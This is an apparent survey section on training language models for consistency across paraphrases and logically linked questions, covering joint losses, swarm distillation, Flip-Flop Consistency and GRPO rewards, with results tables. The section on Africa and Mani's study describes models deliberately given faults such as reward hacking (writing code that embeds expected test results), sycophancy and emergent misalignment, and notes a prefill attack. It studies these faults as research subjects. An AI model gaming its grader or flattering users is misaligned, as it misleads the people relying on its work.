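The transitivity loss fits its rule less well. If a model gives the first two answers probabilities of 0.9 each, the loss is lowest when the third has a probability of 0.81, so it penalizes a model that gives the third a probability of 0.95. A model breaks the rule only when its probability for the conclusion is too low given the first two, so a loss that penalized only that would match the rule better.

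### Added data against the added loss

The table shows RoBERTa's results. A violation is a case in which the model's answers break one of the rules, so two wrong answers that are consistent with each other don't count. Accuracy is measured on the test set for WIQA and for QuaRel, a dataset of two-choice questions about physical relationships. For HotpotQA's comparison questions, the table shows F1 on the development set instead of accuracy.

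| Training | WIQA accuracy / violations | QuaRel accuracy / violations | HotpotQA F1 / violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 77.5% / 12.0% | 80.0% / 19.2% | 75.5 / 65.2% |
| with new questions | 78.3% / 6.0% | 84.7% / 13.3% | 78.0 / 6.3% |
| with new questions and added loss | 78.5% / 5.8% | 85.0% / 10.3% | 76.9 / 7.2% |

The new questions accounted for nearly all of the fall in violations on WIQA and about two-thirds of it on QuaRel. On HotpotQA, the added loss made both scores slightly worse. The loss helped more when labelled data were scarce. With 20% of the original training data, it added 1.8 points of accuracy on WIQA's development set and 1.6 on QuaRel's, though it still lowered the HotpotQA score.

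Asai and Hajishirzi also tested the loss without new questions on WIQA, which already contains some linked questions. Violations fell only from 12.0% to 11.4%. As another control, they added questions made by replacing words with similar ones. They report no notable improvement from this, which is true of violations on WIQA (12.3%), but on QuaRel's development set it cut violations from 19.2% to 14.5%, compared with 13.5% for the questions made with logical rules. QuaRel has only about 2,000 training questions, so extra data of almost any kind may have helped.

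A more general loss can handle any rule that can be written in propositional logic. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, add up the probabilities of all combinations of answers that obey a rule and train the model to raise the total. Take the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal. A model that believes the first statement with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.4 breaks the rule with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the loss is −ln 0.46, or 0.78. The model could reduce this by becoming less sure that a daffodil is a flower. To prevent that, Calanzone and colleagues add the known fact that it is one. Only one combination is then acceptable, and the loss becomes

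−log(p₁ × p₂) = −log p₁ − log p₂

This is ordinary maximum likelihood training on two separate questions. Once the fact is known, the rule contributes only the answer to the second question.

Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on facts about seven subjects and tested it on 85 others. With 5% of the training facts, their loss led to 92% consistency with the rules, compared with 82% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 75% of the facts, both methods reached 98%, and ordinary fine-tuning was slightly more accurate. The rules seem to have helped mainly by supplying answers that were missing from the data. A later version, *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025), applies the loss to Llama 2 models and also covers negation. Before such training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered "true"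 when asked whether an albatross is an organism and also when asked whether it is not one.

### Fine-tuning on paraphrases

For paraphrases, the simplest joint loss penalizes a model for giving two wordings different probabilities. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tried this with MedGemma-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions about medical images. Trained with this loss alone, the model learned to answer "Yes" to everything. They therefore added a second term that rewards the correct answer to each wording:

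L = ½ [ D(p_orig ‖ p_para) + D(p_para ‖ p_orig) ] + λ L_accuracy

D measures how much one set of answer probabilities differs from another and is zero when they match. On 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, the share with conflicting answers fell from 14.6% to 4.4% (16 fewer questions), while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3% (three fewer correct answers). These figures compare the trained model with the original, so some of the improvement may come from the accuracy term alone.

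Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, instead links the wordings in the training text. Each example contains a question and a paraphrase of it. It also instructs the model to restate the question, check that the same option is still correct, and then answer. The loss is the standard text-prediction loss, so it doesn't link separate answers. The model writes only one answer per example, so its output doesn't show whether it made the check.

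To build the test, Choi collected multiple-choice questions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write a paraphrase of every question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then answered all three wordings with the options in eight orders. Choi kept the questions that Llama answered correctly in every order for only one or two of the three wordings.

The consistency score, XParaCon, is based on the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question. It is −log₂ of the average standard deviation over all questions, so an increase of 1 means half as much variation. The table converts the scores back into standard deviations, where lower is better.

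| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | Variation | Mathematics: accuracy | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Variation fell in five of the six cases. In Llama's mathematics results, however, accuracy also fell by 5.3 points, so the lower variation may partly reflect questions that the model got wrong in every wording.

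The comparison has two larger problems. The fine-tuned models were tested with the instruction to paraphrase and check, while the original models received a plain instruction, so the gains could come from the prompt rather than the training. Choi also chose questions on which the original Llama was inconsistent, so almost any change to that model would probably make it look more consistent on them. On general knowledge, Llama's variation fell by 26%, compared with 12% for Mistral and 5% for Qwen.

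*Hallucination-R1* (2026) takes a simpler approach, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to answer difficult paraphrases correctly, again with the ordinary loss. Its measures include group accuracy, which doesn't rise when the model gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase of a question.

### Making answers fit an earlier explanation

A model may explain that sparrows can fly because all birds can, then answer "no" when asked whether penguins can fly. The second answer is right, but it contradicts the explanation. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA2-13B to avoid such contradictions. GPT-4 wrote follow-up questions whose answers should follow from the first explanation, and Claude 2 answered them consistently with it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the resulting data with the ordinary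 loss, which has no term linking related questions.

The instructions told Claude 2 to follow the first explanation even if it was wrong. One example in the prompt starts from the claim that omnivores can use chopsticks and concludes that pigs can too. This method can therefore teach shared errors directly.

The researchers measured consistency by having Claude 2 read an explanation and predict the answer to a follow-up question, then counting how often the trained model gave that answer. A baseline model, fine-tuned on four datasets without the follow-up questions, scored 66.7% on those datasets and 76.1% on seven others. Training with the follow-up questions raised these scores to 73.3% and 79.4%, relative gains of 10.0% and 4.5%.

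Average accuracy also rose, by 2.7 points on the training datasets and 2.3 on the seven unseen datasets. But it fell by about 3 to 4 points on three of the unseen datasets, even though consistency rose on all of them. Across datasets, the gains in accuracy and consistency had a correlation of 0.001. When LLaMA2-13B generated its own training data for one dataset, consistency rose by 4.4% in relative terms, but accuracy fell by 5.4%. The accuracy gains in the main experiment may therefore have come from the knowledge of GPT-4 and Claude 2.

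Another concern is that Claude 2 both wrote the training answers and set the expected answers in the test, so LLaMA2-13B may partly have learned to draw the inferences that Claude 2 would draw. Chen and colleagues did check Claude 2 against six people on 100 follow-up questions. It agreed with them 73.5% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (73.8%).

### Testing on the relations used in training

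Experiments like Asai and Hajishirzi's can separate the effect of new questions from that of a new loss, but they can't show that a model has learned to be consistent in general. The same rules generate the training questions and define what counts as a violation, so a model can do well on the test by learning the particular patterns those rules produce.

Jiang and Zhai found an extreme case by accident. Each passage in their ordering test lists the names, and an early version of the test generator put them in the correct order. After fine-tuning on data from that version, Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered almost 100% of new questions from the same generator, in both wordings and with up to 2,048 names. When the researchers shuffled the names, its accuracy was 62% on the original wording and 66% on the other, on average about four points higher than without fine-tuning.

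They then corrected the program and tested whether training on some relations improves a model's answers about another. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on six relations, such as seniority, arrival order and "left of", and tested it on a seventh, "in front of". One version used pairs of equivalent wordings, and another added a loss that penalizes differences in answer probabilities within a pair. All versions reached 100% on the relations used in training. The table shows the results for "in front of".

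| Training | Accuracy, original / reworded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% / 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Six other relations | 56.4% / 55.0% | 56.6% |
| with paired wordings | 54.5% / 56.6% | 58.0% |
| with paired wordings and added loss | 56.2% / 54.5% | 58.3% |

None of the methods clearly helped, and the joint loss did no better than the paired data alone. Length doesn't explain the failure, although the test included longer lists than the training data. In a second test, on the relative depth of at most 64 objects, training on the six relations lowered the model's accuracy from 82.3% to 75.7% on the original wording and from 89.0% to 76.0% on the reworded version.

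## Training models to agree with themselves without correct answers

Unlike supervised training, training for agreement doesn't require correct answers, which someone has to write or check. A program can detect that a model gave three different answers to five wordings of a question without knowing which answer is right, so researchers can use any questions they can collect and reword.

Such training could also raise accuracy. A model should give a fact it has learned however the question is worded, but if it hasn't learned the fact, its answers may vary with the wording. If so, the most common answer across wordings would usually be right, and it could serve as a pseudo-label, a training target taken from the model's own outputs.

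### When the majority is right and when it is wrong

Suppose a model answers five wordings of the earlier question about when Kublai Khan's son Zhenjin died. The correct answer is 1285. The table shows two possible sets of answers and what happens if training makes the model always give the majority answer.

| | Answers to the five wordings | Majority | Right answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
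| Scattered errors | 1285, 1285, 1285, 1260, 1290 | 1285 | 3 → 5 |
| Stable error | 1294, 1294, 1294, 1294, 1285 | 1294 | 1 → 0 |

In the second case, the model usually gives the year in which Kublai himself died. Training removes the contradiction in both cases, but in the second it removes the only right answer. Without an answer key, there is no way to tell the two cases apart. The wrong answer in the second case even looks more trustworthy than the right answer in the first, because four wordings agree on it instead of three.

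Voting strengthens whichever answer is already more likely. If a question has two possible answers and the model independently picks the right one 60% of the time for each wording, the majority of five is right 68% of the time. If it picks the right one only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. In practice, answers to different wordings aren't independent, and when one misconception causes all five answers, five votes are hardly better evidence than one.

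Researchers have studied such errors mainly by asking a model the same question repeatedly. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as a wrong answer that a model repeats in all 15 further attempts, even if the wording differs. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems. Rewording the question may not help. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites an argument that more varied prompts don't raise the ceiling on majority voting, because the errors remain correlated.

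A simple vote also works only for paraphrase sets. If a model answers "Marsilea" to both the "more species" and "fewer species" questions, the vote is unanimous, and training on it would reinforce the contradiction.

### Swarm distillation

Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained models for agreement alone, using a method they call swarm distillation. Their wordings are templates that put the same item into different instructions. One template might ask whether a sentence is positive or negative, and another whether it is good or bad. For each unlabelled item, the method picks two templates, i and j. It draws an answer ŷ from the model's probabilities under template i, then trains the model to give that answer under template j by lowering

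−log p(ŷ | item, template j)

Over many pairs, the model's output for each template serves as a training target for the others. Hejabi and colleagues later proved that this training pulls the probabilities for all the templates towards their average. If five templates give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.55, 0.3 and 0.2, all five move towards 0.55.

A model can also minimize this loss by giving the same answer to every item, much as MedGemma-4B learned to answer "Yes" to everything. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues trained only a small number of added parameters and used Fleiss' kappa to choose which saved version of the model to keep. Fleiss' kappa is a form of the chance-corrected agreement score κ for more than two answers per item, and it falls when one label dominates.

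The researchers tested the method on 11 datasets that were not in the training data of T0, a model trained on many tasks through written instructions. With the 3-billion-parameter T0, accuracy rose on nine of them. The largest gain was on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy rose from 64.6% to 75.2%. These figures come from averaging the model's probabilities over all templates, but accuracy with a typical single template rose almost as much, from 64.1% to 73.9%. The 11-billion-parameter version improved on all four datasets they tried it on.

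However, agreement and accuracy did not always rise together. On WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to, kappa rose from 0.26 to 0.46 while accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3%. On the first round of ANLI, a harder test of whether one text follows from another, kappa fell from 0.22 to 0.15 while accuracy rose from 34.6% to 38.4%. Some earlier versions of the WSC model were more accurate than the original T0, but selecting versions by kappa missed them, so identifying them required correct answers.

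Zhou and colleagues also ran a control in which they trained the model on each prompt template using only that template's own answers. On RTE this barely changed accuracy (64.9%), so the gain depended on comparing wordings. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a short description, the control produced 4.7 of the 6.4 points gained, and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, it produced 4.3 of 4.7. Much of the benefit on those two datasets therefore came from training the model on its own outputs, whether or not they agreed across wordings.

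Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* that swarm distillation could make a model worse. They applied it to Llama 2 chat models, using open-ended user requests instead of classification tasks. To test the models, they wrote ten paraphrases of each request and had a GPT-4 model estimate how likely each answer was to beat a reference answer.

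| Llama 2 chat model | Average score | Worst wording | Best wording | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 19.5 → 19.3 | 5.4 → 3.9 | 43.5 → 40.3 | 13.3 → 12.7 |
| 13B | 24.0 → 22.1 | 4.8 → 6.0 | 52.1 → 47.8 | 16.3 → 14.3 |
| 70B | 29.2 → 26.4 | 9.4 → 8.0 | 54.9 → 50.2 | 15.6 → 14.8 |

The models became more consistent mainly because their scores on the best wordings fell. In two of the three models, the score for the worst wording also fell. Cao and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted to their own outputs, which may have been noisier or of lower quality than their original training data. Pulling every wording towards the average could also lower the best scores, since they start furthest above it.

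### Flip-Flop Consistency

Hejabi and colleagues designed Flip-Flop Consistency to keep the good wordings from being dragged down by the bad ones. It replaces the average with a vote and gives confident wordings more influence. For each item, it works as follows:

1. The model scores every answer option under each wording. The option with the highest score is that wording's vote.
2. If one option gets more than half of the votes, it becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise, the method skips the item.
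3. A consensus loss trains the model to give the pseudo-label in every wording, including those that voted for something else.
4. The method ranks the wordings that voted for the pseudo-label by how far it beat the next-best option. The top few form a confident group, and a second loss pulls all the other wordings towards that group's average probabilities. The pull is stronger when the gap in confidence is larger.

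A smaller term pulls the confident wordings closer together. If all the wordings already agree with high confidence, the method uses only this term and the consensus loss.

With V wordings and a pseudo-label c, the consensus loss is

L = −(1/V) Σ log p(c | item, wording v)

where the sum runs over the wordings v. Take the five "yes" probabilities from before, 0.9, 0.8, 0.55, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose the only other option is "no". "Yes" wins by three votes to two, and the loss is 0.75. Three-quarters of it comes from the two wordings that voted "no", so they get most of the correction. If the confident group contains the top two wordings, the second loss pulls the other three towards 0.85, where swarm distillation would pull all five towards 0.55. This helps if "yes" is right. If "yes" is wrong, the model becomes more confident in the error than swarm distillation would make it.

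Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each of the same 11 datasets. They measured performance with F1, a classification score that combines how often the model is right when it assigns a label with the share of that label's true cases it finds. Agreement means average pairwise agreement. The table shows average changes in percentage points.

| Training | F1 | Agreement | Standard deviation of F1 across wordings |
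|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | +1.40 | −0.38 | −0.47 |
| Consensus loss alone | +8.36 | +11.68 | −3.05 |
| Flip-Flop Consistency | +8.94 | +11.62 | −3.29 |

Training on the majority answer with the consensus loss alone produced about 94% of the F1 gain and slightly more agreement than the full method. Adding the pull towards confident wordings raised F1 by only 0.58 points on average, and over 40% of that came from HellaSwag.

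F1 fell slightly on WSC and on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The next table compares these two datasets with three on which F1 rose. Hejabi and colleagues checked the original model's majority answers on separate validation items, which gives some idea of how good the pseudo-labels were.

| Dataset | F1 of majority answers | Model's F1, before → after | Agreement, before → after |
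|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 89.2 | 85.4 → 96.3 | 85.2% → 97.3% |
| ANLI, second round | 69.3 | 32.3 → 39.6 | 52.8% → 67.6% |
| HellaSwag | 37.8 | 35.4 → 70.3 | 50.9% → 77.0% |
| WSC | 38.7 | 42.4 → 41.7 | 74.3% → 75.2% |
| WiC | 1.2 | 11.5 → 10.0 | 85.0% → 87.0% |

WiC is close to a pure case of stable error. Random guessing between the two labels would give an F1 far above 1.2, so the model probably gave one label to nearly every item. A majority existed for 99.6% of the items, so the rule for skipping uncertain cases offered almost no protection. Swarm distillation, which doesn't commit to a single answer, got a higher F1 than Flip-Flop Consistency on WiC, WSC and CB, three of the four datasets with the worst majority answers. The WSC and CB test sets have only 95 and 56 items, though, so those two differences may be noise.

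The HellaSwag result is harder to explain. The trained model reached an F1 of 70.3, even though the majority answers had an F1 of only 37.8 and a third of the items had no majority. Copying the majority answers can't fully explain that score. Errors in the pseudo-labels may have partly cancelled out. Or training on its own outputs may have made the model better at using the templates, as in Zhou and colleagues' control. Hejabi and colleagues did not run such a control, so their experiment doesn't separate the benefit of voting from that of self-training.

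The method also isn't entirely free of labels. Hejabi and colleagues trained without correct answers, but they used correct answers on the validation items to choose when to stop training, and they picked different settings for each dataset. Someone without correct answers would have to choose another way, and might do worse.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had similar average gains, with F1 up 7.98 points and agreement up 14.21. This time, F1 fell on WiC and RTE but rose by almost 10 points on WSC. Whether the majority answer can be trusted therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset.

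### Other datasets and unseen wordings

To test whether the gains transfer, Hejabi and colleagues took Qwen models trained on one dataset and tested them on the other ten. They used eight datasets for training, which made 80 combinations, and left out CB, WSC and WiC as training sets because results on those had been weak. F1 rose in 74 combinations and agreement in 64, with average gains of 7.61 and 7.49 points. Including the three omitted training sets would probably have lowered the averages, and it would have tested whether a stable error on one dataset harms results on others.

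Training raised F1 by an average of 7.61 points on other datasets, nearly as much as the 8.94 points on the datasets used for training. Training on COPA, with only 300 items, raised F1 on the other ten datasets by an average of 11.84 points. Much of what the model learned therefore can't have been about particular questions. All the templates come from one public collection, and the model may have become better at handling such templates in general.

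Another test held back five templates on RTE and on each of the three rounds of ANLI. Training on five other templates generally raised F1 and agreement on the held-back ones, as did training on ten, which was tested only for ANLI. On the third round of ANLI, F1 was slightly lower with ten training templates than with five. The held-back templates were new wordings of a familiar task, a smaller change than the new relations on which Jiang and Zhai's supervised training failed.

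All the tests use classification tasks, where a program can count votes over a fixed list of options. To count votes over open-ended answers, it would first need a way to decide which ones mean the same thing. The votes can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning instead of training targets.

### Models that start with a known fault

If training for agreement reinforces whatever is stable, its effect on a model with a known fault should depend on how stable the fault is. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on behaviour, not on reading passages. They gave open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults by fine-tuning, which produced 108 faulty models, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The four faults were:

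- reward hacking: exploiting the way a task is graded, for example by writing code that contains the expected test results
- emergent misalignment: broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on something narrow, in this case risky financial advice
- sycophancy: agreeing with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem
- spurious correlation: rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance"

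Five of the methods fine-tune the faulty model on its own answers to new prompts. One keeps the most probable of three attempts, and another has a separate model rank three attempts. A third keeps an answer only if it matches the model's answer in at least one other format. In the fourth, the model revises its own draft, and in the fifth, it scores its own answer. The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a cue that encourages the fault, such as a user's suggested answer. They train the model to respond to the prompt with the cue as it does to the plain one, by matching either its output or its internal activity.

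The middle column covers all seven methods, and the last column covers the five that train on the model's answers.

| Fault | Runs in which the fault became rarer | Average change in its rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −2 points |
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | about 0 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4 points |

Results varied widely between runs. The two methods that use pairs of prompts had larger effects, cutting reward hacking by about 50 points and raising sycophancy by 10 to 19 points. But models trained with them averaged 26% to 28% on MMLU, little better than guessing, while models trained with the other methods scored about 52%. Some of the fall in reward hacking may therefore come from general damage to the models.

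Africa and Mani's explanation is that sycophancy is stable, because a model can always agree with the user, while reward hacking takes different forms in different tasks. As evidence, they gave the same prompts to Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models' answers differed about ten times as much on the reward-hacking prompts as on the sycophancy prompts. This measures stability only indirectly, because it compares two models rather than one model's answers to reworded prompts.

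The explanation also fits the largest models poorly. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani hypothesize that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the fault stable, but they trained each large model with only one random seed.

### Selection or self-training

Some of the five methods generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove when this makes a fault more common. Let

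η(s) = the probability that an answer shows the fault, given that its score is s

If η never falls as the score rises, picking the highest-scoring answer either makes the fault more common or leaves its rate unchanged, and picking from more answers never lowers that rate. If η never rises with the score, selection makes the fault rarer or leaves its rate unchanged. If η is constant, selection doesn't change the rate.

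Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and the fault appears in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones. The overall rate is 50%. With three attempts, at least one gets a high score 87.5% of the time, so the selected answer shows the fault with probability

0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.575

Fine-tuning on selected answers would then train the model on examples that contain more of the fault than its ordinary output does. The same reasoning applies to factual questions if a model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

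The curves were mostly flat, with the fault's rate varying by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers, so selection should have had little effect. Yet the faults changed a good deal. Africa and Mani varied the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-8B with reward hacking. A single attempt, which leaves nothing to select from, worked about as well as any larger number. With the self-scoring method, one attempt reduced the fault by 22 points, while eight did not reduce it.

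They then ran a control that fine-tuned a model on its single most likely answer to each prompt, without scoring or comparing answers. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs, by 7 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, by about 1 point. Much of the improvement on these two problems therefore seems to come from training on the model's own outputs. Zhou and colleagues' control on HellaSwag and COPA also suggests this.

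The control's results for sycophancy are less clear. On average, sycophancy fell by 0.7 points in the control runs but rose by 4 to 8 points with four of the five methods, so Africa and Mani conclude that selection contributes to the increase. But sycophancy fell in only 30% of the control runs, not much more often than with those four methods. Twenty runs are too few to tell whether the control is neutral or mildly harmful.

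The model's condition before training made a larger difference. Averaged over the five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 points in the assistant-trained version. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the prompt-pair methods and two new ones to ordinary chat models, and several of them reduced sycophancy. Matching outputs also reduced to zero the success rate of one kind of attack, in which someone writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. An ordinary chat model's response to a plain prompt is usually acceptable, so that response makes a good training target. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models were often sycophantic even on plain prompts, and the training copied this behavior.

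## Reinforcement learning with rewards computed over a question group

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score, or reward, can depend on anything a program can check, including how well an answer fits the model's answers to other questions.

### GRPO

Most of the work on question groups uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics. The model answers each question several times, with some randomness so that the answers vary. GRPO then compares each answer's reward with the average for that question:

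advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers the "more species" question four times and is right once. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer then has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. If all four rewards were the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. GRPO also limits how much each update can change the model, and some versions penalize it for drifting too far from the original model.

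The "group" in GRPO's name is the set of sampled answers to one question, not a question group. GRPO becomes joint training only when the reward for an output also depends on how the model handles related questions. The simplest way to do this is to add a reward for agreement to the usual reward for accuracy, as *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) does for questions about images:

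r = r_acc + γ r_con

Here r_acc is the reward for a correct answer, r_con is the reward for agreement across logically equivalent questions, and γ sets how much agreement counts. If both rewards are either 0 or 1, there are four possible totals:

| | Fits the related answers | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 + γ | 1 |
| Wrong | γ | 0 |

As long as γ is below 1, every correct answer receives a higher reward than every wrong one. Without r_acc, a set of answers that share an error would receive the same reward as a set of correct answers.

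### One program for six questions

CC-LEARN, the method of Ye and colleagues, rewards correct answers across six questions that share a reasoning pattern but not a passage. One question is whether the films *Control Room* and *Meeting Resistance* are both documentaries that involve Iraq. Another is whether *Super Size Me* and *Amy* are both documentaries that involve America. These aren't question groups in the strict sense, because the answer to one question doesn't constrain the answer to another.

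Training works as follows:

1. The researchers turn a question into a template, such as "Are Film1 and Film2 both DocumentaryType films that involve Country?" Llama-3.3-70B fills it in with new details to make five more questions.
2. Qwen-2.5-7B-Coder-Instruct, the model in training, reads the template and writes a short program to answer any question of that form. The program can look up simple facts, such as whether a film is a documentary.
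3. A second model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, answers the lookups while the program runs on all six questions.

The reward for the program has three parts:

- accuracy: 0.2 for each right answer, up to 1.2
- lookups: −0.6 if the program makes none, 0 if it makes one, and +0.6 if it makes more
- refusals: −0.1 for each question on which the second model refuses a lookup because it isn't a simple factual question

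Under the group rule, the program gets the accuracy reward only if at least four of the six answers are right. The reward for four right answers is 0.8.

The lookup reward, meant to make the model break questions into steps, is large compared with the accuracy reward. A program that makes several lookups and gets every question wrong can earn 0.6, the same as one that makes no lookups and gets all six right. The refusals are imprecise. In a check of the filter, the second model refused 72% of the multi-step training questions, as intended, but also 46% of SimpleQA questions.

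Ye and colleagues tested the group rule by training another version that received a reward of 0.2 for each right answer, regardless of how many it got right. They also trained a version on only the original questions. The table shows the share of groups in which each version got at least four answers right. ARC contains school science questions, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require unstated reasoning steps.

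| Training | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 30.0% | 29.8% | 12.6% | 45.0% |
| Original questions only | 25.4% | 38.8% | 37.0% | 14.2% | 45.8% |
| Six questions, paid separately | 29.2% | 41.6% | 36.0% | 14.8% | 45.6% |
| Six questions, group rule | 29.8% | 39.6% | 37.2% | 16.0% | 45.8% |

Averaged over the five datasets, the group rule gained 6.4 points over the untrained model, only 0.2 more than separate rewards. With a threshold of five right answers, it gained 5.4 points, 0.6 more than separate rewards. The group rule therefore accounts for at most about a tenth of the improvement. On ARC-Challenge, it gained 10.8 points and separate rewards gained 10.2, while on ARC-Easy separate rewards did better. The margins of error are about 3 to 4 points, so none of the differences between the two is good evidence for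 either rule.

Rewarding each question separately is still joint training, because a program's reward is the sum of its results on six questions. The version trained only on the original questions is a fairer test of joint training, and it gained 5.0 of the 6.4 points. The remaining 1.4 points could come from rewarding one program for several questions or from training on more questions.

The group rule may add so little because it discards information. A program with three right answers gets the same accuracy reward as one with none, so this reward does not lead GRPO to favor the better program. On the other hand, a threshold below six makes the reward less sensitive to errors in the training data. In a manual check of 150 generated questions, 92% had the right answer attached. At that rate, about a third of the groups would have at least one wrong answer among their five generated questions.

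Many of the failures also had little to do with reasoning, since even a sound program gives unreliable answers when its lookups return false facts. When Ye and colleagues used the larger Qwen3-32B for lookups in both training and testing, the StrategyQA score rose from 16.0% to 34.8%.

### Paraphrases that retrieve different documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds documents and a language model answers from them. Rewording a question can change both which documents the search finds and how the model responds to them. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measures these effects separately and introduces Con-RAG, a way to train the model to give similar answers to paraphrases of the same question.

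Llama-3.1-8B answered five paraphrases of each question, using five Wikipedia extracts retrieved for each paraphrase. A larger model judged whether each pair of answers was consistent. The test was then repeated with the same extracts for all paraphrases of a question. The last column shows the overlap in search results, which is the number of extracts retrieved for both paraphrases in a pair, divided by the number retrieved for either.

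| Dataset | Consistent pairs, own documents | Consistent pairs, same documents | Document overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% | 88.5% | 32.5% |
| HotpotQA | 62.5% | 71.9% | 46.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5% | 76.4% | 52.4% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2% | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| ELI5 | 62.8% | 74.2% | 27.1% |
| Natural Questions | 53.2% | 68.2% | 38.9% |

Giving the model the same documents for each phrasing of a question removed between a quarter and a half of the inconsistency, depending on the dataset. Its answers were still inconsistent for between 12% of pairs (on TriviaQA) and 32% (on Natural Questions). Accuracy alone would not have revealed this inconsistency. On TriviaQA, the model's answers matched the reference exactly for 56% of the original questions and 55% of the paraphrases.

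Some early paraphrases changed the question's meaning. For example, "What nationality was Person X?" became a question about the person's ethnic background. Exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA was 37.0% for the original questions and 27.4% for these early paraphrases. Accuracy was 36.4% when the model writing the paraphrases was also given the correct answer. The researchers therefore supplied correct answers when generating paraphrases for the short-answer datasets. Con-RAG can compute its reward without correct answers, but its paraphrases for these datasets still depend on them.

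### Rewarding similar answers

During training, the model answers every paraphrase several times. Each answer's reward is its average similarity to the answers given to the other paraphrases:

r_ij = [1 / ((n − 1)g)] Σ_{u≠i} Σ_m sim(o_ij, o_um)

Each of the n paraphrases has g answers, and o_ij is answer j to paraphrase i. The sums cover every answer m to every other paraphrase u. The similarity measure, sim, is BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation. The researchers count only single words for short answers and add two-word sequences for long ones.

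Suppose a model answers each of three wordings of the question about Zhenjin's death twice. For one-word answers, similarity is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't.

| Wording | Answers | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1285, 1294 | 0.75, 0.25 | +1, −1 |
| B | 1285, 1285 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 |
| C | 1294, 1285 | 0.25, 0.75 | −1, +1 |

The first answer to wording A matches three of the four answers to the other wordings, so its reward is 0.75. Training makes 1285, the correct year, more likely for wordings A and C. If the two years were swapped throughout the table, training would make the wrong year more likely instead, as majority-vote training would.

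This reward also can't directly correct the model when it always gives the same answer to a wording. If the model answered 1294 to wording C every time, every answer would get the same low reward, and the advantages would be zero because GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same wording. The answers to wording C would improve only if training on the other wordings happened to affect them. The consensus loss in Flip-Flop Consistency avoids this problem because it trains the model towards the majority answer on every wording.

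Comparing every answer with all the others is slow. The researchers used six paraphrases and four answers to each, so a full comparison would match every answer against the 20 answers to the other paraphrases. They instead compared each answer with three of these, chosen at random from three different paraphrases.

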